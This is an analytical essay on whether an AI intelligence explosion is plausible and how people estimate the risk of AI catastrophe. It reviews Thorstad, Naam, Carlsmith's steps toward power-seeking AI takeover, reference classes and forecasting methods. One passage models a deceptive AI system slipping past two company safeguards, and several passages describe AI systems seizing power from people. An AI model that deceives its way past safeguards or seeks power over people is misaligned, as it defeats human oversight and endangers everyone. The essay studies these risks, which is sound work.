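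Exponential growth is often too slow to produce an intelligence explosion. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. An earlier blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy made the same point with a savings account, which grows exponentially at 1 percent interest but never gives its owner a "wealth explosion". Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which ends in a mathematical singularity. In Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level shortly before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

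The growth also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model in which the population became infinite in 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, and that its defenders must provide correspondingly strong evidence.

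How low the prior should be depends on which kind of intelligence explosion people mean. Thorstad means machines that exceed us by as much as we exceed mice. Chan and colleagues warned of years of advances compressed into months, which requires far less growth and could stop after a year or two. A person could find Thorstad's scenario wildly implausible and still think the smaller one only unlikely.

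### Why growth would fade

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The capacity of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, only because companies spent far more on research. The productivity of that research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

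Thorstad argues that replacing people with machines would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher. He allows one partial exception, which is that human scientists need ever longer to learn what their predecessors discovered, and machines would not. But even a small decline in productivity compounds over many rounds. If each improvement takes 5 percent more work than the one before, the hundredth takes about 125 times as much as the first. Progress can still accelerate if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so rising difficulty alone does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

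Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. A research project that used to take ten weeks would still need one week for, say, a training run that nobody can shorten. Thorstad thinks it implausible that mining, factory construction and power generation could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. That is surely right, but Chan and colleagues fear an acceleration of about tenfold, so a bottleneck of this size would limit their explosion without preventing it.

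Physical limits would also apply. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet similar limits eventually, and growth to slow while people look for ways around them.

Thorstad's last reason is that more computing power has not brought a proportional gain in intelligence. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-millionfold increase, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

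Thorstad's most interesting argument, that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On the Elo scale used to rate chess and Go players, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad asks advocates to name a measure of intelligence on which their growth claims make sense. The request is fair, but his own comparison with computing power has no clear meaning without such a measure either.

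### Thorstad's answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person to support his claim that smarter designers build proportionately smarter systems. Thorstad objects that a single case from the start of computing cannot show that returns stay high. He also argues that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. The next step of the argument requires machines that can design things themselves, and it is not obvious that Turing's could.

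Bostrom offered several reasons to think that AI would stay easy to improve around the human level. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but modest: simplifying the first computer simulation of a brain, giving a system more to read, and running it on more hardware. Reading the entire Library of Congress would help an AI, but humanity already has that library, and it "has only taken us so far". Two other suggestions, a single brilliant software insight and a sudden shift to general reasoning, seem to him to restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

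The rest of the dispute is about Moore's law. Bostrom supposed that computing capacity had doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant research effort, which would mean that each added unit of capacity took less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that the effort grew, and that a doubling took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also argues that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence.

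The first correction matters less than it seems to. Doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about three millionfold over that period, far more than the eighteenfold increase in effort. Each additional transistor therefore still became much easier to add, and Bostrom's equation would still give faster-than-exponential growth if intelligence kept pace with transistors. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the second correction. If each step up in intelligence takes a fixed number of doublings, then AI became eighteen times harder to improve, and Thorstad is right.

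### Chollet and the friction argument

*The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, centres on the difference between being clever and being able to build something clever. Chollet argued that intelligence works only in a particular situation, through a body, a culture and a set of tools, and that most of what lets people solve hard problems is outside their heads, in language, books and institutions. No single human brain has designed something smarter than itself, and he saw no reason to think that a single AI would. Civilization as a whole does improve itself, most clearly through science, but he judged that science had advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists grew exponentially.

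The argument was aimed at a lone machine that rewrites its own code. It is less effective against the scenario that worries people now, in which a company runs millions of AI researchers that share tools and build on one another's results. Such a group is much more like a civilization than a single brain. The observation about science is still relevant, because those researchers would also face problems that get harder.

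Recent sceptics put more weight on friction. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI makes AI research much easier, but thinks that losses at each stage will keep progress closer to linear. He cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding a complex system reveals more that people still need to understand. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives examples of feedback loops that ran out. Smartphone sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 until around 2015, when most people who wanted a phone had one, and an invasive species spreads rapidly until it has covered all the available territory. These cases make it likely that self-improvement would eventually end, but they give little indication of when, or of how far it would go first.

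### Naam's measurements

Thorstad and Chollet argued mainly from other technologies, but by 2026 sceptics could use data from AI companies. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam did so in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published on 27 September, a day before the Cambridge paper. He estimated that the loop of self-improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement would now trigger only 0.1 to 0.2 others. The first improvement would then lead to a total of 1.1 to 1.25 improvements, including itself, which is a useful gain, but the chain would soon die out.

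Three weeks later, Naam summarised his main evidence in a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). It reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but its researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. That is about seven doublings of token use, each of which came with only about 7 percent more experiments. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores had suggested. Anthropic reported that more powerful AI had been key to maintaining the current pace, which suggests that some of the help from AI only offsets the growing difficulty of the work.

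The number of experiments is a crude measure of research, because a company with a fixed stock of chips may choose better experiments as its AI improves, even though it can't run many more. Naam calls his calibration tentative and asks for better data. He also admits, "I could be wrong", and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

His September essay also said that there was no sign of acceleration, but that claim is now in doubt. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation organization METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models gained as much in the past year as they would earlier have gained in two, and that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. METR attached substantial uncertainty to the estimate, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind it. Progress could also double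 in speed once even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Chan and colleagues calculated that a company could run the equivalent of 20 million workers. Naam replies in his second essay that extra agents mostly add speed, because they can work on many problems at once. On harder problems, he argues, the gain from each additional agent shrinks very quickly and may reach zero. He concedes that experiments on this are scarce. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, seems to be a counterexample, since many people credit it to a large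 swarm of agents. But nobody has published what a hundred agents would have managed on the same problem, so the case does not show how much the other thousands added.

### Shrinking gains on a benchmark

At the end of 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) made a cruder version of the argument from diminishing returns. It compared annual spending on AI with progress on MMLU, a test with thousands of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the test fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi took this to refute the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion.

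Shrinking gains on a benchmark do not show that progress is slowing, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent and gains must shrink near that limit, whether models are improving slowly or explosively. GPT-4 scored about 86 percent in 2023, so no later model could repeat the 16.1-point gain of 2021. The share of remaining errors that a new model removes is a better measure of progress. A rise of 16.1 points from 44 percent, about where the best model stood in 2020, removes 29 percent of the errors, while a rise of 3.6 points from 90 percent removes 36 percent, so the later gain is larger on this measure.

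The spending figures are no more reliable. They come largely from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in companies, and much of that money has nothing to do with raising test scores. This comparison can't establish that the cost has increased, though it may well have, and Garicano and Imas find an increase using better methods.

El Louadi's other main argument is that in sixty years nobody has observed the process Good described. Experiments in self-improvement made small gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and progress followed smooth curves without a sudden bend. This is only weak evidence against an explosion, because the theory predicts a bend only once AI does most of the research, and in 2025 people still did. El Louadi also described current models as narrow and wrote that human researchers had originated every major advance in AI design. Within a year,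 AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The problem was in mathematics, not AI design, but the result makes it harder to argue that models can't do original research.

### Where the ceiling might be

Everyone in this dispute agrees that self-improvement has a limit. That limit could come from intelligence itself, resources, hardware, algorithms or training data.

If intelligence has a ceiling, being smarter stops helping past some point. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that the limits of prediction impose such a ceiling, because small errors in a forecast grow as it reaches further ahead. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only twenty days. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper first written in 2016, quotes his argument and accepts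 the limit, but denies that people are close to it. Its evidence is a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, so the human average is clearly not the maximum.

Resources limit how much computing anyone can build and power, and hardware limits how much each chip can do, but there is room to grow before reaching either limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow human-level thought for a tiny fraction of the energy a data centre uses. It is unclear whether engineers can get anywhere near that efficiency.

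Algorithms also have limits. For some tasks, such as sorting a list by comparing its items, mathematicians have proved the minimum number of steps any method needs, and known methods come close to it. Thorstad suggests that the methods behind AI may also be near the best possible. This is unlikely, at least for learning. A child learns to speak from perhaps a hundred million words or fewer, while large language models train on trillions, which shows that much more efficient ways of learning exist.

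Training data may be the first limit that AI developers reach. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that optimists expect AI systems to overcome it by generating their own training material and then finding a way to learn as efficiently as people do. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the objection that automating every job would require millions of recorded examples of each, which could take years or decades to collect. It argues that AI would first automate AI research, discover methods that need less data, and only then learn the other jobs. This makes sense if AI research needs little outside data, but it assumes that the research can succeed while data is still scarce.

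A ceiling on AI ability gives little protection if it is high. Suppose the ceiling is a thousand times the human level, and that ability starts at the human level and at first doubles every year. After seven years it would be 114 times the human level, compared with 128 without a ceiling. The slowdown would not be obvious until about the tenth year, when ability would be 500 times the human level. Anyone who argues that growth must end therefore also needs to show that it would end early enough to matter.

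### Replies from people who expect an explosion

Proponents of an intelligence explosion accept that ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* models diminishing returns as a force opposing the growing contribution of AI systems to research. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which corresponds to returns to research above 1, the condition for acceleration that Chan and colleagues use. Thorstad's examples from drugs and farming can't settle whether AI progress would slow down, because the balance between the two forces may be different in AI.

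In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) disputes the comparison with slow sciences. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where a computer can check the answers and a model can practise thousands of times. In those fields, models went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Naam's data on how often OpenAI's models needed help suggest that AI research has so far been harder to learn. Research also gives slower feedback, because a computer can check a proof in moments, while a new training method may take weeks to test at full scale.

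Ord supports Thorstad on the mathematics, finding that growth to a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite. Showing that hyperbolic growth is implausible therefore does not rule out some other kinds of very rapid growth.

### What a low probability implies

Thorstad recommends low confidence in the singularity hypothesis. This is an estimate of its probability, but he gives no figure, and the figure matters. Suppose a sceptic is 95 percent sure that the arguments for a slowdown are correct, and would put the chance of an explosion at 20 percent if they were not. The overall chance of an explosion is then 1 percent. If one explosion in ten would kill everyone, the chance of everyone dying is 0.1 percent, and the expected loss is 8 million lives. To lower the chance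 of an explosion to one in a million, the sceptic would have to be 99.9995 percent sure. Nobody should have that much confidence in an argument from Moore's law and drug research, and Naam does not claim it for his own argument.

Someone who doubts an intelligence explosion still has to consider catastrophes that could occur without one. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an explosion had a 20 percent chance, and p(doom) was 2.8 percent. Lowering the chance of an explosion to 1 percent lowers p(doom) to about 1.1 percent. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the example's 1 percent chance of catastrophe if AI improves without an explosion.

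Thorstad thinks this remaining risk is harder to argue for than people assume. If AI develops gradually, rival projects and governments have time to react, so no single system is likely to take control of the world. Less powerful systems might cause financial disasters or misfire weapons, but such harms are far less severe than extinction, which even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause. And if the danger is distant, safety work done now may not suit future AI, so it might be better to leave the problem to later generations who are richer and better informed.

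The first two points are good reasons for a lower number. The third depends on how fast AI improves, and many people who doubt there will be an explosion still expect it to improve very fast. Naam foresees "incredibly rapid" progress compared with almost any other technology. Smith, who is agnostic about an explosion, wrote when he published Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without one. If they are right, governments have perhaps fourteen years to prepare, which is more time than an explosion would give them but hardly enough to leave the problem to the next generation.

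## The view that the risk can be estimated

Thorstad recommended low confidence in an intelligence explosion, and Chan and colleagues warned of one, but neither gave a probability. People who think analysts can estimate this risk much like other risks believe that decisions depend on that number. They argue that a rough estimate with reasons attached is more useful than none, and that methods for making one already exist, though few of them claim to know the true probability.

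### Why they want a number

Every decision about a danger implicitly gives it some weight. Suppose a government rejects a $1 billion programme that would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth. If it values each life at $10 million, a little less than US regulators do, losing the 8 billion people now alive would cost $80 quadrillion. The programme is then worth its price unless the chance of extinction is below about one in 8 million. Officials who reject it are making a forecast, whether they believe the chance is that low or doubt that the programme would work.

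Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, points out in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter, yet people rarely say what probability they start from. He wants a public set of reference figures from experts and from accurate forecasters. Both groups might be wrong, but a reader could at least say how far they disagree and why. He compares this to inflation, for which economists have surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s. But he cautions that nobody knows how to get good forecasts from people about very unlikely events.

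Words are a poor way to express probabilities. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. A team of engineers reports that people are unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. That could mean 5 percent or 25 percent, and a space agency might act differently on each. "Very unlikely" is no better, since it covers both a landing on Pluto and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy. A percentage scale has a hundred grades, and everyone reads them the same way. Percentages can also be checked, which isn't possible with a phrase like "quite likely". If someone has said "20 percent" a hundred times, anyone can count how many of the hundred things happened.

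Alexander argues that probabilities can apply to one-off events, against the usual objection that they belong only to repeatable ones, such as drawing balls from an urn. He uses three coins as examples. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. So does a biased coin, if you don't know which way the bias goes. The third "coin" is an unknown process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into two groups and secretly labelled heads and tails, and your probability of heads is again 50 percent. You know far more about the fair coin than about the unknown process, but the probability is the same because it states only the balance between outcomes, not how much evidence lies behind it.

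Alexander also argues that such numbers are useful. Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, might give a president a 17 percent chance of impeachment. Events the team gives a 17 percent chance happen about 17 percent of the time, and an oil company that relied on its figures would do better over the years than one that picked numbers at random. If a critic insists that 17 percent is not a real probability, Alexander is willing to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

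That is convincing for the kinds of questions on which forecasters have a track record. The future of AI is much less familiar, and Alexander grants that people should be less confident in their probabilities about it. He thinks someone who knows nothing should say 50 percent, and that anyone who finds this absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. The 50 percent is doubtful because it depends on how you divide up the possible outcomes. Total ignorance gives one half if they are "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't", but gives extinction only a third if they are extinction, permanent loss of control and survival. His better point is that nobody is totally ignorant. That doesn't show that people know enough to justify a figure, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say people don't.

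### Ten methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of existential hazard. They graded each method on its rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to a small research group, and usefulness for policy and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
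|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
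| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best-known analytical argument is the doomsday argument. If you are a random member of all the humans who will ever live, you are unlikely to be among the first 5 percent, so the human race probably won't produce more than twenty times as many people as it has so far. One version gives less than a 2.5 percent chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, and another gives a 20 percent chance that it will die out within the next century. At best, an argument like this gives an initial estimate that can be revised with evidence.

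Extrapolation estimates risk from the rate of past events, such as asteroid impacts, on the assumption that the rate will stay the same. If an event has never happened, a toy model can treat it as a short chain of events that have happened. This method is clear but not necessarily objective. Two groups used the same toy model to estimate the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

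A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its possible causes. If several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities; if any one of them is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities and corrects for overlap. According to the glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), an event tree starts from one initial failure and works forward to everything that might follow. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 1975 US study of nuclear reactor safety was the first to use both methods on a large scale. Barrett and Baum (2016) built an early model of this sort for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*.

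Bayesian networks are better at handling causes that depend on one another. Suppose an AI company has two safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in a hundred. But suppose one AI system in ten is a skilled deceiver that gets past each safeguard 91 percent of the time, while the other systems get past each only 1 percent of the time. Each safeguard still fails one time in ten overall, but both fail together about 8 percent of the time. A Bayesian network can represent this because it has a table for each step, giving its probabilities for each combination of outcomes at the steps that affect it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks partly because they don't require a history of catastrophes. Someone still has to supply the probabilities, and Beard and colleagues warn that when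 evidence is sparse, the result depends heavily on the modeller's starting probabilities.

Researchers have adapted large existing models to study extreme pandemics, climate change and asteroid strikes, but for AI they have mostly asked people for their estimates. They can take one person's opinion, average many, or give more weight to people with a better forecasting record. In structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes, but nobody would be alive to collect winnings from a bet on human extinction.

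Every AI estimate that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied on somebody's opinion. They found no best method, and the three that scored highest overall are all hard to use. They wanted structured discussion to replace the loose surveys common in AI. They also complained that researchers kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed, and that few people who gave a personal probability had trained themselves in calibration, which takes only a few hours.

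### Reference classes for AI takeover

There are no past cases of superhuman AI to count, so Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several sets of events that resemble its arrival in some respect and calculates how often the events in each set led to extinction or a transfer of resources.

Recognised threats to human survival, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons, carry an average chance of extinction of about 0.005 percent over fifty years. This figure may be too low for AI, which, unlike an asteroid, could plan. When a much more capable species, mainly humans, arrived, the share of other species that died out ranged from none to 67 percent, depending on what one counts, and averaged 6.7 percent. People who worry about AI often compare it to such an arrival, but animals may die out for reasons that have no parallel in AI.

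No past invention that seemed threatening has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical rule that starts by assuming half a catastrophe in one imaginary case. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated chance of extinction from the next is 0.5 / (*n* + 1), which is 6.25 percent after seven inventions and about 0.6 percent after eighty. Freitas-Groff tried counting both single inventions and broad categories, and got estimates from 0.61 to 6.33 percent. The estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption and on what counts as one invention.

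Across all the classes, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average is between 0.03 and 4 percent, depending on how the classes are combined, which amounts to an expected loss of 2.4 million to 320 million of the people now alive. The estimates for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control are much higher, at 5 to 60 percent, partly because governments and companies, which are also more capable than any individual, control so much today. By these comparisons, people are considerably more likely to lose control of much of the world than to die out.

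Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person needs to reach a high or low figure. This is a fair defence, though the result is modest. Someone who puts the risk near 1 in 6 has to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals, and someone who puts it below 1 in 10,000 has to treat AI much like an asteroid. The averages deserve less trust, because they depend on Freitas-Groff's intuitive weights, and another analyst could get quite different averages from the same data.

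### Carlsmith's six steps

The other common approach breaks the event into steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applied it to a catastrophe in which AI systems take power from people against their wishes by 2070. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

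| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
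| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. For example, he assigned the fifth step only 40 percent because $1 trillion of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina did, is still far from the end of human control, and the world might respond in time. He rounded the total to 5 percent and said to hold it very lightly. When he put low and high values into every step, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

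In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. He did not say which steps had changed, but raising only the third and fifth steps in the table from 40 to 57 percent doubles the total. Readers can also revise individual steps, which they can't do with an unexplained p(doom). A reader who thinks that progress since 2021 has settled the first two steps can set both to 100 percent, leave the rest unchanged, and get 9.9 percent.

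Carlsmith's figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He put less emphasis than earlier writers on very rapid progress and self-improvement, and the catastrophe he describes could happen without either. An explosion would matter most at the fifth step, because it would leave people less time to correct their mistakes.

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying them is valid even if, as some critics object, the steps are not independent. Similarly, the chance of drawing two aces from a pack of cards is 4/52 times 3/51, even though the first draw affects the second. The conditional probabilities are psychologically difficult to estimate, however. By the fifth step, you have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage despite everyone's precautions, and estimate how well that world would cope. A person who keeps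 picturing today's world will give too low a number. Carlsmith acknowledged this danger but had no complete solution.

### When each step is a range

Giving each step a single probability hides how unsure people are about it. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, each with a probability of 50 percent. The chance of all four is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25 percent. Now suppose we are less sure, and think each step is equally likely to have a probability of 90 percent or 10 percent. The average for each step is still 50 percent. If the value for each step is independent of the others, there are sixteen equally likely combinations.

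| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 65.6% |
| Three | 4 | 7.3% |
| Two | 6 | 0.81% |
| One | 4 | 0.09% |
| None | 1 | 0.01% |

In eleven of the sixteen combinations, the risk is below 1 percent. One low value makes the whole product small, and high values at other steps can't offset it, because multiplying by a probability, even a probability of 1, never raises the product.

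Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applied this reasoning to a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumes advanced AI has arrived. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7 percent. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty was 50 percent or more. Their geometric mean, an average that very small values pull down sharply, was 1.6 percent. Bates took this as the best estimate and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

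The pattern is real, but 1.6 percent is the wrong figure for most decisions because expected losses depend on the ordinary average, which stayed near 15 percent in Bates's simulation. The sixteen combinations above have a geometric mean of 0.81 percent, but their ordinary average is still 6.25 percent. If sixteen planets each faced a different one of these risks, we should expect to lose one planet. An insurer who set premiums based on 0.81 percent would go bankrupt. Bates grants that people can dispute whether 1.6 percent gives fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the spread.

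The spread makes research more valuable, because finding out whether the risk is tiny or enormous is worth a great deal of money. Bates's results suggest studying whether people could stop a misbehaving AI before it took over, since this was the main point on which the survey's self-described experts differed from the other respondents. Bates thinks that if the chance of stopping it is about 60 percent or better, we very probably live in a low-risk world.

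Picking each answer separately is a problem because it assumes that the probability of one step is unrelated to the probabilities of the others. If all four steps in the example depend on a single unknown, such as how hard it is to control AI, then either all four are 90 percent likely or all four are 10 percent likely. The average risk is then half of 65.6 percent plus half of 0.01 percent, or about 33 percent, which is more than five times the earlier figure. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when steps are linked like this. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the next, so the simulation probably puts too many worlds, half of the total, below a 3 percent risk.

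### Missing routes and long chains

A chain of steps gives the probability of one route to disaster. Carlsmith described his total as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He considered adding a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out people who deliberately use AI to seize power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives no probability, but it lists harmful use, careless organisations and competition between developers alongside AI systems with the wrong aims. It also separates sudden catastrophes from a gradual handover of decisions that people eventually can't reverse. Blocking one route lowers the total risk only if the same danger doesn't arise by another route. Three more independent routes at 2 percent each would raise a 5 percent risk to 10.6 percent.

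Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also make the estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Someone who never gives a step more than 90 percent will give at most 53 percent to an event with six steps and 28 percent to one with twelve, even if the event is practically certain.

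Carlsmith tested for this by rewriting his argument with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to just under 5 percent. This agrees with his six-step estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because he already knew that estimate, as he more or less admits. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he also replied that not dividing a claim into steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He is right, which is a reason to try several versions of an argument with people who haven't yet seen an overall probability.

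Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, thought its framing biased readers toward low numbers. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* proposes asking how people would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how they would avoid one. The choice of framing can change the estimate greatly, even when each probability looks moderate. If safety requires five things to go right and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of safety is 59 percent and the risk is 41 percent. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong and each has a 50 percent chance, the risk is 3 percent. Deciding which structure fits AI requires evidence about the world, beyond the arithmetic.

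### Models people can argue over

Since no single model structure is reliable, some researchers build models that let users change the assumptions. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents one based on Carlsmith's steps. It includes estimates by reviewers of his report, with a median of 9.15 percent. It also fits a curve to the spread of those estimates, and on that curve about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17 percent. Users can enter their own numbers and decide how much weight to give the steps compared with outside evidence such as reference classes.

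Its developers cite a decades-long dispute among oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and public agencies over what to do with old oil platforms off the Californian coast. Once the groups had a shared model to discuss, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan, which became state law. AI is a harder case, because two experts may give 15 and 80 percent for the same step, and they can use the model to find that disagreement but not to settle it. Other researchers ask for less precision. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025), assessors place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind both.

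Regulators now want estimates of this kind. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but doesn't define them. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that there is no consensus on what those methods are, and that most work on catastrophic AI risk still describes scenarios without giving their probabilities. Nobody can yet specify most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as nuclear engineers can for a reactor before they combine the probabilities.

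## The view that no estimate is reliable enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are not good enough to act on, and that governments should leave them out of their decisions. By contrast, regulators who ask developers to model catastrophic risks assume that the results will be good enough.

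The two computer scientists object to basing public policy on forecasts of extinction. They don't object to such forecasting as an academic activity, and they allow that it may help companies and other private decision makers. But if a government restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, some people and companies lose by it, and the government owes them a reason beyond the probability itself. If two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would change the law without first asking for their evidence.

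The line between public and private is less clear for AI than this suggests, because a company that relies on its own forecast when deciding to train a more powerful system is taking the risk on everyone's behalf.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by deducing the answer from a trusted theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

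### No past cases and no theory

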